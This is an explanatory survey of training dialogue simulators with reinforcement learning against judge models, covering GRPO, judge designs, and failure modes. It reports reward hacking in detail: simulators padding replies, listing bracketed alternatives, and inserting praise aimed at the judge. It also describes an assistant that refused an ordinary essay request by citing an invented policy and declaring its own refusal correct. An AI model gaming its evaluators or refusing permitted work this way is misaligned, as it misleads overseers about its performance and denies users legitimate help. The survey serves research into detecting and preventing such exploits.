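# Failure modes of reinforcement learning for dialogue simulators: reward hacking, all-fail groups and collapse to stereotyped outputs

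## What a dialogue simulator is and how judges train it

A dialogue simulator is a language model that writes the human side of a conversation. Most researchers call it a user simulator, because the human is nearly always someone using an AI assistant. Engineers were already building artificial users in the 1990s to test spoken dialogue systems. Recently, several groups have begun to train simulators by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For simulators, the judge scores how closely the output resembles a person's.

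This kind of training can fail in three ways. The simulator may learn to get high scores from the judge instead of resembling people, it may get no usable signal because every attempt fails, or it may settle on a few stock outputs. All three can result from the normal operation of the training loop, without a bug.

A simulated conversation starts from a task intent, a short description of what the user wants, such as topics for a cybersecurity workshop. The simulator reads the intent and writes an opening message, an assistant replies, and the simulator responds in turn. This continues until the simulator emits a marker that ends the conversation or the conversation reaches a turn limit. The assistant isn't given the intent, so it has to infer what the user wants from the messages, as it would with a real person.

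*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that a simulator without an intent is hard to steer towards any particular task, while one with a fully detailed intent just repeats it. The paper therefore uses an intent that states the overall goal but leaves the details and wording to the simulator.

### What simulators are for

One use of a simulator is to train an assistant. An assistant needs long conversations to learn to do well over many turns, but real people are slow and expensive, and exposing them to a half-trained model is not always safe. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) let an assistant talk to a simulator for up to five exchanges. Two judge models scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average was the assistant's reward. The simulator is then the assistant's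 environment in the reinforcement learning sense, because it determines what happens next based on the conversation so far. A predictable simulator therefore exposes the assistant to only a narrow range of the conversations it will meet later.

Simulators also serve as test users in benchmarks. τ-bench, ToolSandbox and CRMArena-Pro measure assistants or agents in conversation with a simulated user, and the choice of simulated user can change the result substantially. GPT-4o's score as the assistant in coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when Naous and colleagues switched the simulated user from a prompted assistant to UserLM-8b, their purpose-built simulator. The third use is safety audits, such as those run with Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), where an auditor model can play the user in conversation with the model being tested.

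### Why a good assistant makes a poor user

The simplest way to get a simulator, and still the most common, is to tell an existing assistant to act as a user, but this works badly. Developers train assistants to give complete, well-organised, helpful answers, and assistants keep these habits when they play a user. Real users type as little as they can, reveal what they want piece by piece, and leave once they have it. A prompted assistant writes clean, cooperative messages and tends to keep chatting. Naous and colleagues found that better assistants made worse simulators. On their measure of how varied the vocabulary of opening messages is, real users scored 94.0% and GPT-4o in the user's role scored 74.4%, although its prompt told it to avoid verbosity and make occasional typing errors.

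Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, measured the same habits in newer models. They split each task intent into sub-goals, the separate pieces of information the user has to convey, and recorded when each one appeared. Real users conveyed 56% of their sub-goals in the first message, while the two prompted assistants in that comparison conveyed 70% to 77%. The typical real user used 34 words per sub-goal, and the prompted assistants used between 77 and 190.

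### Two aims that pull against each other

A useful simulator has to sound like a person and carry out the task intent. Gul and colleagues call these naturalness and task fidelity. If a simulator omits a requirement, the assistant fails the task and the benchmark wrongly counts the failure against it. This may explain some of the 17 points GPT-4o lost, since UserLM-8b is not especially good at conveying everything in its intent. If the simulator conveys everything but sounds unnatural, the assistant's score may not reflect how it performs with real users.

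Most current simulators either convey the user's goals well or sound human, but not both. Gul and colleagues tested a dozen of them on 2,000 task intents and measured coverage, the share of sub-goals that the simulated user conveys, and how often conversations passed as natural. A conversation passed if at least one of three detectors scored it 0.5 or higher for being human, a fairly lenient bar. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted to play the user, reached 79.7% coverage but passed only 10.2% of the time. UserLM-8b, fine-tuned on real human turns, passed 50.2% of the time but reached only 64.2% coverage.

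Both kinds of simulator have trouble with longer tasks. When a task has one sub-goal, UserLM-8b covers it 88% of the time and passes for human in 76% of conversations. With seven sub-goals, it covers 47% of them and passes in 29% of conversations. GPT-5.6-Luna, another prompted assistant, still covers 78% at seven sub-goals, but only about 1% of its conversations pass for human.

Real conversations in the same test scored 96.0% on coverage and 100% on naturalness, so people can achieve both aims at once. Their coverage score is somewhat inflated, because Gul and colleagues extracted the sub-goals from these conversations. The aims conflict when a model is being trained, because the easiest way to reach full coverage is to put every requirement in the first message, which is also one of the signs of a simulator. The same team trained UserLM-2.0 on rewards for both aims to try to avoid this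 conflict.

### The kinds of judge

Training a dialogue simulator to sound like a person requires building a judge, because a program can't check that quality the way it checks the answer to a sum. Designs differ in the input the judge receives and in what it compares the output with.

The simplest kind of judgement is an absolute rating. A prompted language model reads the simulated conversation and rates its naturalness, say from 1 to 5, based on a few examples in its prompt and whatever it has already learned about human behaviour. Gul and colleagues tried this as an alternative to their main method. Their best prompt was off by an average of 1.2 points on held-out examples, a large error on a five-point scale.

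Other judges compare the output with what the real human wrote at the same point. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that reads the user's earlier messages and then two replies to the same context, one real and one simulated, in random order. The judge rates which reply the human wrote on a scale from 1, meaning the real reply is clearly the human one, to 7, meaning the judge takes the simulated reply for the human's. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) also gives the judge the real turn, but has it assess how close the simulated turn is in meaning and whether it contains all the same information. Wang and colleagues object to this kind of matching because the same person in the same situation could have said many other things, so a perfectly human reply can share no content with the recorded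 one.

Comparing conversations is not enough to make a judge reliable. Gul and colleagues also tested a judge on picking the real conversation out of a pair. With its best prompt, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A checklist judge scores several criteria separately. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a simulated customer on whether the reply fits the customer's profile, how well the simulator reasoned before speaking, whether the reply follows from that reasoning, and whether the customer resists manipulation by a pushy sales agent. The average of these scores goes into the reward. Similarly, to measure coverage, a judge model counts how many sub-goals the user's messages address. This count is comparatively factual but still has errors. In Gul and colleagues' training runs, the coverage judge was off by about 0.77 sub-goals per conversation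 compared with a stronger model's labels.

The remaining design, a discriminator, needs no written instructions. It is a classifier trained to tell real human turns from simulated ones, and the simulator's reward depends on how well it fools the classifier. Gul and colleagues used a small classifier, with 395 million parameters, and gave a reward of 1 if it put the probability of "real" above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They argue that naturalness has too many unspoken dimensions, such as phrasing, pace and how a follow-up relates to what came before, for anyone to write them all into a prompt. They showed the classifier only the user's turns, because with the assistant's turns included it could separate real from simulated conversations perfectly by the assistants' style, and the simulator could not have improved its score.

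### One training step

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Training normally starts from a simulator that has already had supervised training on human turns.

A step begins with a starting point: a task intent, or a conversation so far, or both. From it the simulator samples several complete attempts, or rollouts, and these form a group. In Wang and colleagues' work a rollout is one message, preceded by some private reasoning. In Gul and colleagues' it is an entire conversation with an assistant, of up to six user messages. The judge gives each rollout a score, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages:

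$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the judge's score for rollout $i$, mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $A_i$ is the advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory the second model would take up.

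Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage. So when the rollout is a whole conversation and it scores badly, training makes every message in it less likely, even an excellent third message.

The advantages then enter the objective that training tries to maximise. In slightly simplified form it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

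Here, $\theta$ denotes the simulator's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ the simulator with those parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over starting points and sampled groups. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current simulator divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that produced it. Clipping removes any gain in the objective from moving this ratio more than $\varepsilon$ away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, which limits how far one batch can move the simulator. Wang and colleagues and Gul and colleagues both set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2.

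The last term is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the simulator's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that training started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

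which is zero where the two models agree and positive elsewhere. Suppose the simulator has become ten times as likely as its starting model to use some token. The expression then comes to about 1.4. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04, which makes the charge 0.056. Gul, Wang and Gandhi and their colleagues all used 0.001, and the charge drops to 0.0014, against advantages that are typically around 1. The starting model exerts some pull on these simulators, but not much.

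### An example with four rollouts

In an invented example, the task intent is to find a cheap weekend away by train with a child. The assistant has just asked where the user is leaving from and how much they can spend. The real user answered "leeds. not loads tbh, 200?" The simulator samples four replies, and a comparison-based judge rates each against the real one from 1 to 7.

| Rollout | Simulated reply | Score | Advantage |
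|---|---|---|---|
| A | "from leeds, 200 max if thats doable" | 5 | +1.26 |
| B | "I will be departing from Leeds with my six-year-old daughter, and my total budget for the weekend is £200." | 2 | −0.63 |
| C | "Leeds. does my daughter need her own ticket" | 4 | +0.63 |
| D | "Great choice! Here are some tips for planning a family trip by rail." | 1 | −1.26 |

The mean score is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.58, so A's advantage is (5 − 3)/1.58, or 1.26. After the update, the simulator is slightly more likely to write short, loosely typed answers like A and C, and slightly less likely to write like B or to take the assistant's role as D does. A coverage judge would have ranked the replies differently, because B conveys the town, the budget and the child in one reply, while C never answers the question about money. If the reward combines both judges, the ranking depends on how the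 designer weights them.

The formula keeps only the relative standing of the scores. If the judge had given 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 and 2.8, the advantages would have been the same, even though differences that small could easily be noise in the judge's scoring.

### Where the failures enter

Reward hacking, a rise in the judge's score without any gain in realism, originates in the judge. Suppose this judge favours complete information and gives B the 5 and A the 2. The two advantages swap, and the same arithmetic now trains the simulator to write like an assistant. The scores are the formula's only information about human behaviour, so it cannot correct the judge's error. Gandhi and colleagues observed this with their matching judge, whose scores rose throughout training while the probability that the model assigned to real human turns fell.

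An all-fail group, in which no rollout meets the success criterion, can leave the simulator with nothing to learn from, because each score is compared with the group's mean. If all four replies slip into the assistant's role and score 1, the mean is 1 and every difference from it is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and *OR Else* (2026) describes the usual way to avoid dividing by zero, which is to add a small constant to the denominator. The advantages are still zero, however, so the judge contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), which studies search agents rather than simulators, notes more generally that near-equal scores push a group's contribution towards zero, however many of its rollouts were wrong. A pass-or-fail discriminator makes such ties more likely. Four conversations that it rates at 0.02, 0.10,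 0.30 and 0.45 all earn 0, and unless some other part of the reward separates them, the simulator learns nothing from how close the last one came to passing.

Stereotyped collapse, the narrowing of a simulator's outputs to a few that score well, can happen because the objective scores outputs one at a time. Wang and colleagues define theirs as the expected reward of a single sampled reply. A simulator that always answers with A scores 5 each time, while one that sometimes answers with C scores less on average, even if real users in that position often reply with a question of their own. Gul and colleagues describe naturalness as a property of a whole corpus, but a judge that reads one reply cannot detect whether the simulator has given the same reply to a hundred other people. The KL penalty is the only term that compares distributions, and it is weak at a $\beta$ of 0.001.

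## How a simulator learns to exploit its judge

Before training, developers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings on a sample of ordinary text. This is little evidence that the judge will be accurate on the text that training produces, because training moves the simulator towards everything the judge rates highly, including what it rates highly by mistake. After enough updates, the simulator writes text unlike anything in the sample, and nobody has checked the judge's scores on such text against human ratings. The scores can then keep rising even as the text becomes less realistic.

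Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two causes. One is noise. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error. Selecting outputs with high scores then means selecting partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of any rise in the score that is real is

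$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

When the judge's errors vary as much as quality does, half of each gain in score is a gain in quality. Because quality still rises, this kind of noise can't explain a fall in quality.

Quality can fall when the judge's score stops tracking it outside the range the judge was trained on. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training examples, the judge will score longer answers higher at any length, and training will keep lengthening them after extra length stops helping. The same applies to a discriminator that stays fixed while the simulator trains.

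*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a score correlates with true quality on the starting model's outputs, but training a model to raise that score leaves its true quality lower than the starting model's. This definition is stricter than one that requires only a failure to improve, and the main experiment on simulated dialogue meets it.

### The overoptimization curve

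Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the rise and fall carefully. They used reward models, which are judges trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human opinion. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained a language model to raise its score from one of the smaller reward models and tracked its score from the large one.

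The small judge's score kept climbing. The large judge's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A smaller $b$ therefore means that training can go further before quality starts to fall. In these experiments $b$ shrank steadily as the small judge grew, while $a$ hardly changed, so a larger judge postponed the fall and gave a higher peak.

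With or without the KL penalty, the large judge's score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty just stopped the movement sooner, much as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

The safe distance also depends on how much human preference data the judge learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

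$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data and $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, moving further brings no benefit and risks a fall. More data pushes this limit out very slowly. To double the gain, a developer has to raise the number of comparisons to the fourth power, which turns a thousand into a trillion. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. It can't say how far it is safe to train against a prompted judge, because a prompted judge hasn't learned its task from a set of comparisons at all.

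All of these experiments trained assistants to follow instructions. The curve is good evidence about judges in general, but it does not show how quickly a simulator learns to exploit its judge.

### A simulator trained against a judge of its own size

The most direct evidence on dialogue comes from Gandhi and colleagues. They used DailyDialog, a collection of short two-person conversations about daily life. They cut its 11,118 training dialogues at every turn, which gave 76,052 examples in which a model reads the conversation so far and writes the next turn. The model therefore plays one person talking to another, not a user talking to an assistant. They started judge-based training directly from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, an assistant model with 3 billion parameters, without first doing supervised fine-tuning on human turns.

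The model wrote 16 replies for each context. Another copy of the same assistant acted as the judge and gave each reply two scores from 0 to 1. One was for similarity in meaning to the real turn and the other was for completeness of information, so the highest possible reward was 2.

Gandhi and colleagues had first compared people's ratings of 50 turns with those of Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried. The correlations were only 0.34 for the speaker's intention and 0.35 for style, so they left both out of the reward. The correlations for similarity and completeness were above 0.5. Opus was too expensive to use in training, so they used the small Qwen model as the judge, since its scores for these two criteria correlated with Opus's at above 0.5.

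This check doesn't guarantee that the small judge agreed with people at all, because the two correlations were only a little over 0.5 and both would have to exceed about 0.71. The reward also had no term left for style, where the trained models later differed most obviously from people.

One version of the model replied directly, and another wrote out its reasoning first. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the model on the real turns and trained another version with a likelihood objective, which rewards reasoning that makes the real next turn more probable. Two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the real turns, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate turn in each pair or declared a tie.

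| Model | Judge's reward at the end (maximum 2) | Mean log-probability of real turns | Win rate against real turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood objective, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | no wins |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | no wins |

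The log-probability measures how likely the real person's words are under a model. If these figures are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, as is usual, the starting model assigned each token of a real turn a typical probability of about 2.8%. Training on the judge's reward lowered that to 1.2% without reasoning and to about 0.004% with it. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 18%, and the likelihood objective raised it to 29%.

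The annotators judged the replies directly and never preferred one from either judge-trained model, so the replies themselves were bad. Low log-probabilities alone couldn't show this, because a simulator that always gave the same perfectly human answer would also assign a low probability to most of what people really said. The sample is small, but with no wins in 100 replies the true win rate is probably below about 3%, compared with 36.5% before training. The 2.5-point gap between supervised fine-tuning and the likelihood objective could easily be due to chance.

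### The exploits and the weaknesses behind them

The judge-trained models produced text that almost any reader would find odd. The version without reasoning wrote implausibly long monologues full of side worries and repeated statements. The version with reasoning was excessively polite and kept affirming what the other speaker had said. Gandhi and colleagues list five recurring exploits but don't trace each one to a cause, so the explanations below are inferences from the judge's two criteria.

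| Exploit | Likely weakness in the judge |
|---|---|
| Very long replies | Completeness gives credit for what a reply includes and takes nothing off for what it adds |
| Restating details of the conversation | Shared details make a reply look close in meaning to the real turn |
| Needless clarifying questions | A question can name the right topic without committing to an answer that might be wrong |
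| Several alternative replies in brackets | The judge gives credit for the alternative that matches and overlooks the rest |
| Repeating recent turns word for word | Recent turns share their topic and much of their wording with the real next turn |

Completeness is the easiest of these to analyse. Let $T$ be the set of facts in the real turn and $S$ the set in the simulated one. The judge is in effect estimating

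$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}$$

Adding facts to $S$ can raise this fraction but never lower it. In the earlier train example, the real user answered "leeds. not loads tbh, 200?" A simulator that wrote "I'm leaving from Leeds (or maybe Bradford) and I can spend £100 (or £200, or £300)" would earn full marks for completeness. Dividing by $|S|$ instead of $|T|$ would penalize this answer, because each wrong or surplus fact would lower the score. The similarity-in-meaning criterion should also have discouraged such answers, but a 3-billion-parameter judge evidently did not apply it strictly enough.

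Coverage has the same flaw when the task intent spells out every sub-goal, as Gul and colleagues warn.

Judges make similar mistakes in other fields. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with judges that checked answers against a list of criteria. They compared the training judge's decisions with those of stronger judges and found that it tended to accept answers that met only part of a compound criterion, treat implied content as stated, and accept a loose match of topic. Models increasingly exploited these errors as training went on. Errors that follow a pattern are much more dangerous in training than random ones, because a model can learn the pattern.

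A simulator can also exploit a judge that compares how human replies seem instead of matching content. Wang and colleagues cap their reward at 5 on the seven-point scale partly because a reply that the judge finds much more human than the real person's may well be the result of reward hacking.

### Why reasoning made it worse and patches failed

Reasoning let the model raise the judge's score further, from about 1.4 to about 1.8, but the likelihood of real turns also fell further. The reasoning receives the same advantage as the reply, so training reinforces any line of thought that leads to a high score. With this judge, that presumably meant working out what a complete and similar-looking reply would contain, then including all of it. On Gao and colleagues' curve, the reasoning model was further past the peak.

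The model trained on the likelihood objective also reasoned before replying, and it predicted real turns better than the fine-tuned model that did not reason, so reasoning itself was not the problem. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies whatever objective the model is trained on. This fits their results well, although the results come from one small model and one collection of dialogues.

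During development, the team also tried to fix the reward by filtering out some of the simpler exploits and adding a reward based on length, but new exploits appeared.

Penalizing one exploit can push the simulator to another, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a monologue scores 1.8, a reply with bracketed alternatives 1.6, and a short, natural reply 1.2. The developer adds a length penalty that lowers the monologue's score to 1.0. The bracketed reply now scores highest, so training moves the simulator toward it. A patch helps only if nothing still outscores natural text, and the developer usually learns about the next exploit when the simulator starts using it.

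*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train assistants directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that patching can ever be complete. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, apart from trivial cases, an unhackable reward must rank all possible models in the same order as the true objective does. No realistic list of patches gives a judge of human conversation that property. A flawed judge can still be useful if training stops early enough.

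### Whether a better judge is enough

Gandhi and colleagues trained their simulator against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and all of the exploits it learned worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. This doesn't show that a stronger judge would be safe, because text fitted to one judge's mistakes will usually do worse with another. To find out whether Opus is a safe judge, someone would have to train a simulator against it and see what exploits it finds. Cost and rate limits kept the team from doing so.

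Mahmoud and colleagues varied the judge used in training and found that stronger judges substantially reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Stronger judges also didn't help when the list of criteria left out important ways an answer could be bad. In those cases, judges using the list preferred the trained model, while judges working without it preferred the model from before training. Similarly, even a judge that measured completeness perfectly would give full marks to a monologue that contained every fact in the real turn.

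Generally capable judges can also be tricked. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying this problem after one of their training runs collapsed into very short outputs such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct. They then tested many judges on reasoning questions, replacing the answer with a single punctuation mark or an empty opening phrase. Strong models, including commercial ones, sometimes accepted these as correct even though they had the right answer to compare with. Larger judges were often easier to fool than mid-sized ones. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several judgements, did not reliably help.

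Retraining a judge on 20,000 examples of empty openings labelled as wrong brought the error close to zero, even for phrases not among the examples. So a developer can fix a known weakness quite thoroughly. However, this judge was grading questions with right answers, and a judge of conversation has other weaknesses.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful comparison of judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. As in Gao and colleagues' work, they used a strong model's scores as the ground truth. Their strong model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The judges were smaller Qwen3 models trained to reproduce those scores. Ordinary judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's. Liu and colleagues then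 used GRPO to train three assistants, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these judges.

Every assistant trained against an ordinary judge ended up hacking it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from that judge while their score from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak gpt-oss-120b score and delayed its fall but did not prevent it. The score also fell when the 14-billion-parameter judge had detailed criteria for each question, written by gpt-oss-120b, and when training included a KL penalty, at all four weights tested from 0.001 to 0.1. Gandhi and colleagues give the KL weight in their own run as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another, both within that range.

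A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted its performance in training. The 14-billion-parameter ordinary judge with detailed criteria agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet only training against the ordinary judge led to reward hacking. Gandhi and colleagues also chose their judge by its agreement on a fixed sample, as most developers do.

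Reasoning judges did not solve the problem, even though the assistants' scores from the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose along with their scores from the training judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. In one output that Liu and colleagues read, the assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B refused to write a 350-word essay about habits a person should change to become successful. It claimed that the platform's policy did not allow it to write text, printed a line announcing the end of the response, added a note saying that the refusal was correct, and then quoted an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The strong judge gave the answer a 9. The assistant used the same strategy throughout the hundred or so examples that the team inspected.

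The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. In the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with a baseline's, the same assistant scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The two Qwen-based assistants scored lower than this assistant. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt for gpt-oss-120b several times, adding rules against this pattern, but the model still failed to detect it.

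In 2022 Gao and colleagues left deliberate manipulation of the judge out of their account because they considered their models too weak for it. They warned that their curve might not hold once models could do it. It did not hold in this experiment, since the score from the model standing in for the truth never fell. This also makes hacking harder to detect. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, treats a gap between the training judge's score and that of a stronger judge from another model family as a sign of hacking, but here the scores rose together.

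The reasoning judges had been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which may be why text that earned undeserved high scores from them also did so from gpt-oss-120b. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that imitation stage, the assistants showed ordinary reward hacking, scoring high with the training judge but low with gpt-oss-120b. A better judge delays reward hacking and removes the cruder exploits, but if training continues for long enough, the exploits that remain may be harder to detect from the scores.

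### Praise written for the judge

The equivalent trick for a simulator would be to include text aimed at the judge in its output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports this behavior in a model that simulates environments rather than users. The model predicts what a terminal, a search engine or a phone would display after an AI agent takes an action. A judge model compared each prediction with the real response and rated it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

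During reinforcement learning, the simulator began to insert praise, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", into the output it was supposed to predict. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both behaviors raised the score without making the simulation more faithful.

The team responded in three ways. First, for some of the training data, they had programs that could mark a prediction right or wrong. They mixed this rule-based reward with the judge's ratings in a ratio of one to nine, so praise could not affect part of the reward. Second, they told the judge to sort the content of each prediction by type and to require an exact match wherever the real output was fully determined, so praise inserted there earned nothing. Third, they extracted the prediction from the model's output before judging, so praise in the model's reasoning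 never reached the judge. With the combined reward, training converged stably.

The extraction step is easy to apply to dialogue simulators that reason before they write, and it adds almost no overhead. The rule-based reward applies only partly. A program can check whether a simulated user ended the conversation, stayed within a plausible length or copied an earlier turn word for word, but the judge is still needed to assess whether a person would have written the message at all.

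## Rewards that are harder to exploit

The matching judge in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment gave credit for every fact a reply shared with the real turn and penalized padding too little, so padding raised the score. Other designs reward a reply for passing as the real user's, let one serious fault cancel all other credit, or replace the judge with the probability of what people really said. Each design blocks some of the known exploits but has drawbacks.

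### Passing for the real user

Wang and colleagues reward a reply if a judge could mistake it for the real person's, regardless of its content. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on PRISM, a collection of conversations that people from 75 countries had with AI assistants, and on a collection of Reddit comment threads. They call the PRISM data Chat. For each target message, the simulator receives some of the person's earlier conversations, a short persona that another model generated from those conversations, and the current conversation so far. It generates four candidate replies.

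The judge is Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters. It compares each candidate with the real reply and gives a score $s$ from 1 to 7, which becomes the reward

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A score of 4, which means the judge can't tell which reply is real, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn the maximum, 0.67.

Following its prompt, the judge rates each reply from 0 to 1 on whether it responds to the right thing, whether this person would plausibly have that aim, and whether the style and length fit. It then subtracts penalties for copying text, speaking in the wrong role, attacking claims that nobody made and sounding like an assistant. To help the judge detect copying, a program flags any five-word run that a reply shares with the person's history or the current conversation. The difference between the two totals determines $s$.

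In one training example, the assistant had just explained where rain comes from and offered to say more about the water cycle. The person usually typed in lower case and often left out question marks.

| Criterion | Real reply: "is it safe to drink the rain" | Simulated reply: "What is the water cycle?" |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the right thing | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Plausible aim | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Style and length | 1.0 | 0.3 |
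| Total | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The simulated reply is 0.8 behind, which the prompt converts to a score of 3 and a reward of 0.33. A matching judge would probably have given it a very low reward, because the two questions ask for different information. With this judge, it loses mainly because of a capital letter and a question mark. Adding more facts would not have helped, since length counts as part of style.

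The example also suggests how a simulator could exploit this judge. If it had typed "what is the water cycle" and earned full marks for style, it would have been only 0.1 behind, which converts to a score of 4. The reward would have gone up by half for a change in typing alone. That change is an improvement here, but a simulator that then dropped punctuation for every user, including careful ones, would produce a caricature.

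### Why the reward stops at 5

If the same person wrote two replies to one message and the judge compared them in random order, the average score over many such pairs would have to be 4, because neither reply is more human than the other. A simulator that averages well above 4 must therefore be exaggerating whatever the judge associates with humans. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of reward hacking in preliminary experiments.

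The cap removes the incentive to score above it. Suppose four replies in a group score 7, 5, 4 and 2. Without the cap, their advantages are +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39, so training mostly reinforces the first reply. With scores capped at 5, the advantages are +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63, so training reinforces the first two replies equally and pushes hardest against the last, which is an obvious fake.

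The protection is partial. A trick that lifts every reply to 5 still gets full reward, and because 5 is above 4, the reward still favors a slight overshoot. The cap also creates ties, so if all four replies score 5 or more, every advantage from the judge is zero.

A separate length penalty blocks the most common exploit. If $\ell$ is the ratio of the simulated reply's length to the real one's, the penalty is

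$$p = \min\left\{\lambda_{\text{short}} \max\left(\frac{\ell_{\min} - \ell}{\ell_{\min}}, 0\right) + \lambda_{\text{long}} \max\left(\frac{\ell - \ell_{\max}}{\ell_{\max}}, 0\right),\ p_{\text{cap}}\right\}$$

On Chat, replies between 0.6 and 1.4 times the length of the real reply incur no penalty. On Reddit, the range is 0.8 to 1.1. The weights $\lambda_{\text{short}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{long}}$ are 0.40 and 0.20 on Chat, where the penalty can't exceed 0.40. A Chat reply three times as long as the real one is penalized by about 0.23. Each point on the judge's scale adds 0.17 to the reward, so a reply that long would have to gain more than one point from the judge to offset the penalty.

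The length band penalizes some lengths at which the person could have replied. This partly conflicts with the main argument for this reward, which is that the same person could have said many different things. A bigger limitation is that the judge needs a real reply to the same context, so training can only use real conversations cut off at some point. The simulator therefore never has to continue a conversation shaped by its own earlier messages. The judge is also about 50 times the size of the simulator and has to process a long history for every comparison.

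### What people made of the replies

Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people to read a user's history and pick the real reply from a pair. Each figure below is the share of 600 choices, covering 100 target users, in which people picked the simulated reply, with a 95% confidence interval. The main baseline was the similarity reward, which scores how well a reply matches the content of the real one.

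| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | .49 ± .06 | .41 ± .05 |
| Similarity reward | .50 ± .06 | .52 ± .05 |
| Turing reward | .57 ± .05 | .50 ± .05 |

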